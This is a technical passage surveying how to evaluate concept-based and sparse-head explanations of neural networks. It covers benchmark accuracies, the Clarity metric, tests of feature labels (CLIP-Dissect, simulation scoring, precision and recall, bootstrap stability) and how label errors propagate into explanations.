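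The table gives accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. LaBo (Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP to score images on concepts from a language model. LM4CV (Yan and colleagues, 2023) searches for a small set of concepts and uses a dense head. Both work only with a CLIP backbone.

| Backbone and dataset | Random | LM4CV | LaBo | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.55 | 53.72 | 78.69 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
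| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.52 | 14.64 | 44.82 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.04 | 3.77 | 24.27 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.37 | 3.63 | 41.97 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| Trained on ImageNet, ImageNet | 41.49 | – | – | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| Trained on CUB, CUB | 68.91 | – | – | 53.51 | 75.79 |

Limiting NEC clearly lowers the accuracy of random concepts in most of these comparisons. On ImageNet with CLIP, they reached 18.04% at an NEC of 5 but averaged 39.63% over six limits from 5 to 30. VLG-CBM lost much less, reaching 59.74% at an NEC of 5 and averaging 62.70% over the six limits.

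The last row is an exception. Its backbone was already trained to identify the bird species in CUB, and random concepts were 15 percentage points more accurate than the label-free model and within seven points of VLG-CBM. This backbone's features separate the species well, so even five random mixtures of those features per class probably carry a good deal of information about the species. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes a head that uses all k random concepts, whereas a sparse head can use the five most useful of hundreds for each class.

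LM4CV's results are weak evidence about its concepts. Because its head is dense, all classes must share the same five concepts at an NEC of 5, and five numbers are too few to separate 200 species. The random baseline could use a different five for each species, drawn from a pool of 512.

### What a limit on weights can and cannot do

A low NEC does make explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on CUB, kept only the five largest weights for each class, and counted how many predictions changed. For VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5, only 0.12% changed. For models with no limit on NEC, 49.21% changed for the label-free model, 81.40% for LaBo and 98.34% for LM4CV. A list of five concepts thus describes nearly the whole calculation for VLG-CBM but omits a decisive part of it for the other models.

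This improvement affects the arithmetic claim but not the naming claim. When Srivastava and colleagues refitted the other models with an NEC of 5, they still found wrong or unhelpful explanations. LaBo's explanation for classifying a yellow bird included the statement that a yellow head "is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom". The shorter list made this phrase easier to notice but did not make it a more accurate description of what the feature detects.

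Limiting the number of weights restricts how much unnamed information a head can combine, but not how much a single score can contain. Suppose a head has one weight for "cardinal", on a feature that detects cardinals perfectly but is labelled "red plumage". The head has the lowest possible NEC and makes no mistakes, yet the label is wrong for every other red bird. A tight limit may even favour such features, since the head has fewer features with which to identify each class.

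VLG-CBM's training labels depend on the class as well as the picture, so some of its accuracy advantage at an NEC of 5 may come from information about the class rather than more faithful concepts.

### Concept precision at similar accuracy

Checking whether the names are right requires comparing them with what the images contain. Panousis and Marcos (2026) made this comparison in *Clarity* for the bird photographs in CUB and the scenes in SUN, a dataset with 102 annotated attributes. Their main measure was concept precision, which is the share of concepts marked as present by human annotators among those a model treats as active on an image.

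They obtained concept scores in two ways. The first used CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name, with no human annotations. The second used a predictor, a linear layer on CLIP's image features that they trained on the annotations. On CUB, the similarity scores had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57 for the attributes, which is close to guessing, while the predictor's scores had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88.

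A second learned layer then selected the active concepts for each image, and the head used only those. This sparsity is per image, whereas NEC counts weights per class. The researchers tried three ways of encouraging it: an L1 penalty, a penalty on the number of active concepts (L0), and a method that gives each concept a probability of being active (Bernoulli). In all three, the selection layer was trained only from the class labels, so training did not directly reward selecting concepts that were present.

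The table shows results on CUB with the larger of two CLIP models. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive on an image. For each method, the researchers report the setting with the highest Clarity, a combined metric.

| Concept scores | Selection | Class accuracy | Sparsity | Concept precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 68.8% | 0.974 | 0.175 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
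| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| Predictor | L1 | 77.3% | 0.941 | 0.474 | 0.67 |
| Predictor | L0 | 80.0% | 0.843 | 0.339 | 0.56 |
| Predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The two Bernoulli models differed by about one percentage point in class accuracy and were almost equally sparse, but one had three times the concept precision of the other. Across both sizes of CLIP, precision ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 with CLIP's scores and from 0.33 to 0.54 with the predictor's. The most accurate model in the table had the lowest precision. It had about 50 active concepts per image, and roughly one in seven was correct. On a photograph of a cactus wren, a model of this type selected 27 concepts and got two right, while a predictor-based Bernoulli model selected 12 and got six right.

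The CLIP-based models had only slightly higher precision than a predictor-based model that treated nearly every attribute as active. That model's precision was about 0.11, because roughly that share of attributes is present on a typical bird.

Panousis and Marcos also warn against binary concept accuracy, which counts correct "absent" decisions as well as correct "present" ones. The CLIP-based L1 model scored 88.2% on this measure but had a precision of 0.175, and the predictor-based Bernoulli model scored 90.2% but had a precision of 0.538. Most attributes are absent from most images, so a model can score well by marking nearly every attribute absent.

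Even a model trained on human annotations can trade precision for accuracy. The researchers fitted an ordinary head to the predictor's scores and varied the probability a concept needed to count as active. As they raised this threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 to 0.9, class accuracy fell from 81.1% to 61.7% to 15.4%, while concept precision rose from 0.19 to 0.65 to 0.88. Much of the useful information about the species was therefore in scores for attributes the predictor rated as unlikely, as in the experiment with fours and fives.

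The researchers also tested existing designs with the CUB attributes as concepts. The post-hoc model had a precision of 0.109. The label-free model had an accuracy of 74.1% but a precision of only 0.0006, which is doubtful because attributes chosen at random would reach about 0.1. These models don't select concepts for each image, so the researchers counted a concept as active if its contribution was large, whether positive or negative. That rule treats "NOT a rosy breast" as a claim that the breast is rosy. This may explain some of the low precision, but probably not a figure so far below chance.

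### The Clarity metric

Panousis and Marcos combine sparsity (S), concept precision (P) and class accuracy (A), each between 0 and 1, in a harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smallest of the three values. For the CLIP-based Bernoulli model, with values of 0.956, 0.182 and 0.764, the ordinary average is 0.63, while Clarity is 0.38. High accuracy and short explanations therefore can't make up for false concepts.

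The same property makes Clarity an indirect measure of whether the names are right. At the threshold of 0.9, the predictor-based model had a precision of 0.88 but a Clarity of only 0.26, because its class accuracy was low. Precision is therefore worth examining separately when judging the names, though it ignores concepts that were present but inactive and counts a concept with a tiny contribution the same as one that decides the prediction. It also requires annotations for every image, which is why the study used CUB and SUN rather than a larger dataset such as ImageNet.

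To test whether Clarity agrees with human judgement, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people online. Each person saw 30 bird photographs, along with the concepts a model had treated as active and how much each one contributed. They rated whether the model had classified the bird correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). The researchers call a model's average rating its trust score.

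Predictor-based models had an average trust score of 0.79, while CLIP-based models averaged −0.03. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with trust across models.

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of the three parts | 0.97 |
| Concept precision | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three parts | 0.91 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Class accuracy | −0.47 |

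The study used 100 photographs and 800 pairs of a photograph and a model, which implies that these correlations come from only eight models. The models fall into two groups, with an average Clarity of 0.56 for the predictor-based models and 0.25 for the CLIP-based ones. Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with trust, and eight models are too few to show that Clarity is better than precision alone. The negative correlation with class accuracy is not statistically significant.

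The difference in trust between the two groups is better supported because it draws on all the individual ratings. People trusted a classification more when the concepts came from a predictor trained on human annotations. But the trust score averages ratings over correct and incorrect classifications, so it measures how convincing the explanations were, not whether they helped people recognise the model's mistakes.

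## Testing whether a feature matches its label

A label such as "water" can be wrong because the feature is on in pictures without water, or because it is off in pictures that contain it. Tests differ in how well they detect each error.

### How existing units get their labels

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of a fixed set of concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) reports that the method enlarges a unit's activation map to the size of the image, keeps the strongest 0.5% of the unit's activations over the whole collection, and compares the resulting regions with the marked pixels. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. A concept counts as a match if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since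 two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share only about 8% of their area.

CLIP-Dissect labels units without annotated images. It computes CLIP's similarity between every image in a collection and every phrase in a list, and records the unit's value on each image. It then picks the phrase with the highest CLIP probability for the images that strongly activate the unit, after a deduction for phrases that are probable for images in general. The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of a scene classifier, where each unit's correct label is its class name. With Broden's vocabulary, it produced the exact class name for 58% of units, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. On 500 random hidden units, its descriptions were a good match 65.5% of the time.

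CLIP-Dissect always returns the best-matching phrase on its list, so some users discard labels with low similarity scores. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) kept only the labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer of their vision transformers. A cut-off at the layer's average keeps a similar number of labels whether most are good or bad, so passing it is weak evidence that a label is right.

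Another approach compares images that activate a unit with images that do not. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used photographs of scenes whose objects people had listed, and linked those objects to a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia. For each of 64 units, a logic program searched for a category that covered the activating images and excluded the others. The reasons for a label are easy to inspect, but the program can only use objects that the annotators listed.

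Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Each description is a guess based on a limited set of texts, so it needs to be tested on other texts.

### Looking at the strongest examples

The most common test is to show people the inputs with the highest values for a feature and ask whether the label fits them. This takes little effort and can expose labels that are plainly wrong, but the result depends heavily on the dataset the inputs come from.

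In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of several neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these sources could have confidently given the neuron a label that failed on the other two.

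Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. A clear pattern in a unit's top-ranked sentences is therefore not evidence that the unit has a single meaning.

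Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster on one topic. The four sources also occupy different regions of BERT's feature space, which explains why the topic changes with the source. Image collections may differ less than these texts, but a label derived from ImageNet photographs still needs testing on the photographs the model will receive.

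### Predicting activations from the description

In a stricter test, a judge predicts the feature's behaviour from its description, on examples that were not used to write that description. Bills and colleagues did this with simulation, which scores a description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same test to latents.

Detection and fuzzing replace the numerical estimates with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge receives whole examples and predicts which ones should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge receives examples with certain words highlighted and predicts whether those words activate it. Some highlights are correct and others are deliberately misplaced.

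All three scores depend on which examples the judge sees. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain how a wrong description can get a perfect simulation score. Bills and colleagues computed the score on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so the description fits them. The mistake can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share q of all texts do, the chance of this is

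1 − (1 − q)⁵

which is about 0.5% when one text in a thousand mentions 2001. The score will almost never register the error. Adding random texts helps slowly. It is more efficient to look for texts that contain the named thing and check whether the feature responds to them.

### Precision and recall on annotated data

If annotations show which inputs contain the concept, researchers can count both kinds of error. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 images, and the feature labeled with that concept is on in 400 images, including 90 of those 100. The feature is then on in 310 images that lack the concept and off in 10 that contain it.

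| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Feature off | 10 | 9,590 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is how often the feature is on when the concept is present, which is 90/100 = 0.90. Precision is how often the concept is present when the feature is on, which is 90/400 = 0.225. Accuracy is the share of all images in which the feature is on and the concept is present, or the feature is off and the concept is absent, which is (90 + 9,590)/10,000 = 0.968.

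The accuracy is high because the concept is rare. A feature that was never on would score 0.99. The 20 strongest examples may also all contain the concept, since they could all be among the 90 correct images. Yet when the feature is on and the head gives it a nonzero weight, an explanation that names the concept will be wrong more than three times out of four. Low recall instead causes explanations to omit the concept when it is visible, as happens with absorption in sparse autoencoders.

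Huang and colleagues did this kind of count on the language-model descriptions. They took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (the top 0.6%) whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, they used GPT-3.5 to generate 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether these fitted the description.

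The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions (recall), and 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted the descriptions (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron activates, not the neuron as a detector of what is described. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday", and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 score was 0.56. Within this group, its correlation with the simulation score was −0.1, so the highest-scoring descriptions were no more reliable than the rest. The researchers counted any activation above zero as a response, and a stricter threshold might have given higher precision.

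They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as representing years, they could give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with its value for another year, and check whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons had the effects their descriptions suggest. As with the removal of latents, this failure cannot occur in the last step of a sparse linear head, but the errors in precision and recall can.

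### Which scores detect a wrong label

Researchers have used many formulas to express the match between a unit and a label as one number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 of them with two sanity checks. Both start from a unit and its correct concept, with a list of the inputs that contain the concept:

- **Missing labels.** Remove a random half of the inputs from the list. This imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
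- **Extra labels.** Add random inputs until the list is twice as long. This imitates a label that is too general, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

Each change makes the label worse, so the score should fall. A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units in both checks. The researchers required this for real units in image and language models and for simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. The table shows the percentage of real units whose score fell. It uses precision and recall as defined for a detector; the paper swaps the two terms.

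| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (includes inspection of top examples) | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fails |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | Fails |
| Correlation, top and random examples | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fails |
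| Correlation, all examples | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Passes |
| Area under precision–recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Passes |

AUC measures how well the concept labels separate inputs that activate the unit from those that don't, and inverse AUC measures how well the unit's values separate inputs with the concept from those without. Balanced accuracy also fails in both directions. Two other formulas gave borderline results, and one of them is a version of the formula CLIP-Dissect uses to choose labels.

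Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 1% of inputs, doubling the list mislabels only about 1% of the remaining inputs, so the score from a formula that averages over all the remaining inputs hardly changes. Every formula except precision passed the extra-labels check on simulated units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, but latents in a sparse autoencoder are usually active much less often.

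For the feature that is on in 400 images, the scores that pass are low enough to suggest a poor match with the label. F1 is 0.36, IoU is 0.22, and correlation is 0.44 if the feature is treated as either on or off. Balanced accuracy, which averages the feature's accuracy on images with the concept and its accuracy on images without it, is much higher at 0.93.

The two rows for correlation use the same formula and differ only in the examples. The formula failed when Oikarinen and colleagues took half of the examples from the unit's strongest activations and half at random, as Bills and colleagues had done. In a second experiment, they used units whose correct concept was known, such as the output units of classifiers, and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation over all examples scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the top-and-random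 version and 0.67 for precision alone. Cosine similarity came second, but it is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

Correlation is probably the best single score for a sparse linear head, since the head multiplies the feature's actual value rather than a yes or no. It does not show which kind of error is present, so precision and recall are worth reporting too. Passing the two checks is only a minimum requirement, and no formula can correct for wrong annotations.

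Annotations may also lack the right concept. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) found features for the mast of a ship, which the dataset's annotators had not marked, and for the blaze on a dog's face, which was smaller than any marked part. The paper proposes a score that needs no concept names. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, represents the image regions that activate a feature, and the score measures how similar those regions are across images, compared with random regions. A high score suggests that the feature responds to one kind of thing, but it does not test whether the feature's label is correct.

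### Editing the input

Annotated photographs cannot always show which of two things that occur together a feature responds to. If nearly every picture of water in the test set has a blue background, a feature for blue backgrounds will have high precision and recall for "water". Editing a picture can separate the two. One edit to photograph B could replace the lake with dry ground but keep the blue sky, and another could turn the lake grey but keep the water. If the label is right, the feature should turn off after the first edit and stay on after the second. The reverse result would suggest that the feature responds to the colour.

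The result from one edited picture may not hold for others, so the test needs many pairs, including some in which the editor adds water to dry scenes. The edits must also look natural. Kumar and Ahuja warned in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) that deleting part of an input can produce something unlike any real input, on which a network's behaviour may be unpredictable. For example, covering the lake with a grey rectangle removes the water, but the rectangle itself could also change the feature's value. A useful control is an equally large edit that leaves both the water and the background colour unchanged, which should hardly change the feature's value.

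Other tests generate new pictures from the label instead of editing existing ones. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the prompts then serve as annotations, which are incomplete because a picture generated from the prompt "cardinal" may also contain water. These tests tend to favour labels that are too specific.

### Scores that do not depend on the names

Some measures of "faithfulness" test the arithmetic claim and not the naming claim. Kumar and Ahuja studied methods that explain an existing classifier through concepts found automatically in its deep features. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept score by its stated importance, adds up the products for each class, and compares the result with the classifier's real output. One of its two error scores is

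SURF-EMD = (1/2N) Σ |p − p̂|

where p is the probability the classifier gives to a class, p̂ is the probability calculated from the explanation, and the sum runs over all classes and all N inputs. Zero means perfect agreement and 1 means none.

They compared SURF with two earlier measures on three explanations whose quality they had fixed in advance. The first was a perfect explanation that used the classifier's own weights. The second kept the correct concept directions but had random importances, and the third had random directions and importances. The table shows the percentage of the classifier's predictions that each earlier measure reproduced from the explanation, along with the SURF error.

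| Explanation | C-SHAP measure | ICE measure | SURF | SURF-EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0 | 100 | 97.5 | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 97.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.883 |

The C-SHAP measure trains a small network to rebuild the deep features from the concept scores, and it rated the random explanation far above the perfect one. The ICE measure also rebuilds the deep features but does not use the importances, so it could not detect that they were wrong. In the SURF columns, the top class was still right 97.5% of the time with random importances, but the probabilities were badly wrong, so matching the predicted class is not enough.

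Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on an object classifier, using five concepts per class. The best, which used a sparse autoencoder, had a SURF-EMD of 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. They concluded that none of the methods was faithful to the classifier.

A sparse linear head would get a SURF score of zero as an explanation of itself. SURF is more informative when the sparse head is used to explain the dense network it replaced. In either case, changing a feature's label from "water" to "loud music" would not change the score.

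The same limit applies to tests that insert or delete concepts inside a model. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to locate phrases in an image, then expresses the classifier's features as a combination of those phrases. On ImageNet, the method scored 0.973 for how well the top concepts restored the classifier's performance and 0.902 for how much removing them reduced it. FACE, a method whose concepts have no names, scored 0.952 and 0.939. The scores show that the classifier's decisions depend on the components, but whether "pointy ears" is the right name for one of them still depends on CLIP.

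### Labels that change with the sample

Even a sound score can choose the wrong label by chance if the test set is small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far each score may be from its true value. For accuracy, precision, recall and IoU, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

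where n is the number of inputs that count towards the score. In the example with 10,000 images, all of them count towards accuracy, the 400 with the feature on count towards precision, and the 100 with the concept count towards recall. With δ = 0.05, the margins are about 0.014, 0.07 and 0.14. Accuracy is thus the easiest of the three to measure and the least useful. When a labelling method compares many candidate concepts, δ has to be divided by their number, which widens the margins.

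To show how stable a label is, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error from a single sample. Their procedure works with any labelling method:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the test images, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the label it chooses.
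3. Repeat this K times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until together they account for at least t of the K runs.

The researchers used K = 100 and t = 95. If "lake" won 60 runs, "water" 25, "river" 11 and other words 4, the set would be "lake", "water" and "river". Reporting only "lake" would hide the fact that the data don't determine which of the three fits best. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

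The method guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the correct concept, provided that this concept is among the candidates and its true similarity to the unit exceeds that of every other candidate by some margin. The minimum is higher when the margin is large, the dataset is large and the candidates are few. The margin for a real unit is normally unknown, so it is hard to turn the guarantee into a definite percentage. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so any peculiarity of those images affects every run.

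"Correct" here means the concept with the highest similarity under the chosen score, so the guarantee does not cover consistent errors in the concept values, such as those CLIP makes. The highest-scoring concept may also be a poor match if no phrase on the list describes the unit. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from a limited sample, so a separate test has to establish how well the winning label fits.

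### Checking a sample of a large head

The label-free ImageNet model has about 4,500 named features, too many to test thoroughly. A random sample can give an estimate for the whole head, provided that it reflects how much each feature matters. The first step is to run the model on data like those it will meet in use and add up the size of each feature's contributions to the predicted classes:

Tⱼ = Σ |wⱼaⱼ|

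Feature j's share of the total is Tⱼ divided by the sum of T over all features. The tester draws, say, 100 features with replacement, each with probability equal to its share. A feature with 10% of the total contribution will come up about ten times. It needs only one test, but the result counts each time it is drawn. The percentage of failures estimates how much of the total contribution comes from features with unreliable labels. If every feature had the same chance of being drawn, the percentage would instead estimate how many features have unreliable labels, even though many features may hardly affect any prediction.

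The tester should decide what counts as a failure before looking at the results. For example, a label might fail if its precision or recall is below 0.8. To estimate precision, the judge can examine a random sample of the inputs on which the feature is on, including those where its value is low. Features that are never exactly zero need a threshold for counting as on, such as the value at which their contribution becomes large enough to appear in an explanation.

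Recall is harder to estimate. In the example with 10,000 images, only 10 of the 9,600 images with the feature off contain the concept, and a random sample of 100 from those 9,600 would probably include none. It is better to start from images that contain the concept, and to find them through captions, existing annotations or a manual search, without using the feature or the model that trained it.

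Suppose that 15 of the 100 draws fail. The best estimate is 15%, but another sample would have given a different number. With p = 0.15, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

or roughly 9% to 23%. With 60 failures in 400 draws, the interval would be about 12% to 19%, so halving its width takes four times the work. The interval applies only to data like those in the test. If a bird classifier later receives pictures from a different region or camera, its features need a new sample.

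### The judge's own errors

The interval also assumes that the judge is always right about whether an image contains the concept. The judge, whether a person or a model, should see the image and the phrase but not the feature's value or the predicted class, because either would suggest an answer. If the judge is a model, it should not be the one that supplied the training labels or chose the names.

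Small error rates can have a large effect when a concept is rare. Suppose a judge recognises the concept in 95% of the images that contain it and correctly rejects 95% of the others. The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 images.

| | Images | True cases of the concept | Cases the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 400 | 90 | 101 |
| Feature off | 9,600 | 10 | 489 |

Measured precision would be 101/400 = 0.25, close to the true 0.225. Measured recall would be 101/590 = 0.17 instead of 0.90, because so many images lack the concept that the judge's false reports far outnumber the real cases.

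To estimate the judge's error rates, careful annotators can label a random sample of the same images without knowing the judge's answers. For a rare concept, they should check extra images among those the judge marked as positive and adjust for the uneven sampling. If s is the share of true cases that the judge recognises and r is the share of other images that the judge correctly rejects, the corrected frequency of the concept is

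( reported share + r − 1 ) / ( s + r − 1 )

For all 10,000 images, this gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 0.01, or 100 images, which is correct. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in r. If the annotators had estimated r as 0.94 instead of 0.95, the result would be negative. For rare concepts, it is safer to have people recheck every image the judge marks as positive than to rely on the formula.

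The error rates may also differ between images with the feature on and images with it off. Suppose a feature labeled "water" actually responds to blue backgrounds. A judge that mistakes blue backgrounds for water will make most of its false reports on images where the feature is on, so the label will appear more precise than it is. The annotators therefore need to measure the error rates separately for the two groups. If the annotators disagree about what counts as "water", the label is too vague to test, and the tester has to define it more narrowly before counting errors.

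## How label errors pass into the explanation

A failed test shows that a feature does not match its label, but how much harm the mismatch does also depends on the head. The head has a separate weight for the feature in each class, so the same mismatch can decide one prediction and have no effect on another.

### The reader's error

Suppose someone knows the weights of a head, looks at a picture and trusts the labels. To work out the score, this reader gives each feature the value gⱼ that its label implies for the picture, while the model uses the actual value aⱼ. Both add the same bias, so the two scores differ by

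model's score − reader's score = Σ wⱼ(aⱼ − gⱼ)

In the cardinal example, suppose the feature labelled "water" really responds to blue backgrounds. A third photograph, C, shows a cardinal on a branch against a blue sky, with no water.

| Term | Weight | Model's value | Value the label implies | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (−3.0) | – | – | – | 0 |
| "red plumage" | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
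| "conical beak" | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "water" | −1.0 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Score | – | −0.5 (rejected) | 0.5 (accepted) | −1.0 |

The reader expects the head to accept the picture, but the head rejects it. If the weight on "water" had been −0.3, the model's score would have been 0.2, and the reader would have predicted the outcome correctly despite the wrong label.

Someone who starts from the explanation "rejected because of water" makes the same mistake in reverse and infers that the photograph contains water. They may notice the error if they have the photograph, but they can't if they have only a summary of thousands of predictions.

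For a choice between two classes, c and d, only the difference between their weights matters:

error in the comparison = Σ (w_cⱼ − w_dⱼ)(aⱼ − gⱼ)

The head may also have a class for the summer tanager, another red bird. If the tanager's weight on "water" is also −1.0, the mistake lowers both scores equally, and the reader still predicts correctly which bird scores higher. If its weight is 0.5, the mistake shifts the comparison by 1.5 towards the tanager, which then scores much higher relative to the other bird than the reader expects.

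If a feature takes a range of values, the reader also needs a scale for gⱼ. One reasonable choice is the feature's average value on pictures that contain the concept and its average on pictures that don't. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses a similar substitution to score descriptions of neurons in image networks. It simulates a neuron's activations from a description, scales them with two parameters to match the size of the real ones, and puts them in place of the real ones. The score depends on how much the network's final output changes. One neuron in the study activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. The label "snow" would be right for its highest values but wrong for the moderate ones, and a linear head multiplies both by the same weight.

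Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured how much is lost by relying on the descriptions of a whole layer. They replaced one component of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the component's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent. Llama 3 8B then read each description alongside a text and rated how strongly the latent should be active on the last token (a word or part of one). Paulo and Belrose fed these ratings into Pythia in place of the latents' real activations.

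Llama predicted activity far too often, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled its ratings to match the distribution of each latent's true values. Even then, when they simulated all the latents, Pythia predicted text about as badly as when they set the component's output to zero, so the descriptions were hardly more useful than no information. Replacing the latents whose descriptions had the best detection scores did less damage than replacing the same number at random, which suggests that detection scores identify the more reliable descriptions.

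Paulo and Belrose attribute the result mainly to false alarms. Even if the descriptions let a judge recognise 99% of inactive latents as inactive, the remaining 1% would produce over 300 false alarms among 32,768 latents, about ten times the number of real activations. The actual figure was around 80%. Rescaling removed many of the false alarms but also many correct activations.

A sparse head leaves the reader far fewer latents to check. With 20 latents per class, correctly identifying 99% of the inactive ones would leave about 0.2 false activations per input. At 80%, there would still be about four, as many as the real terms in a typical explanation. The experiment may also overstate how many errors come from the descriptions, because Llama probably caused some of them and a stronger judge might make fewer.

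### How errors add up

Suppose a class has 25 features, each with a weight of 0.2, and each feature typically differs by 0.3 from the value its label implies. Each feature then adds an error of about 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the score. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the typical total is √25 × 0.06 = 0.3. If all the features are wrong in the same direction on the same pictures, the total is 25 × 0.06 = 1.5.

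Between these extremes, let n be the number of features, w their common weight, s the typical error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two features. The typical total is

w s √( n + n(n − 1)ρ )

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.50 |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the error, because 25 features form 300 pairs. The formula assumes all the weights have the same sign. When some are positive and others negative, shared errors partly cancel.

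Errors become shared when features respond to the same unnamed property, such as a blue background that raises "water", "lake" and "boat" together. They can also become shared when one feature carries information about another's concept. Debole and colleagues call this entanglement and give the example of a score for "bangs" that also depends on hair colour. To measure it, they train a model to predict the true concepts from the learned scores and record how useful each score is for each concept. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of score i's usefulness that relates to concept j, the measure for score i is

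Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ logₖ Pᵢⱼ

where k is the number of concepts. It is 1 if the score is useful for a single concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them.

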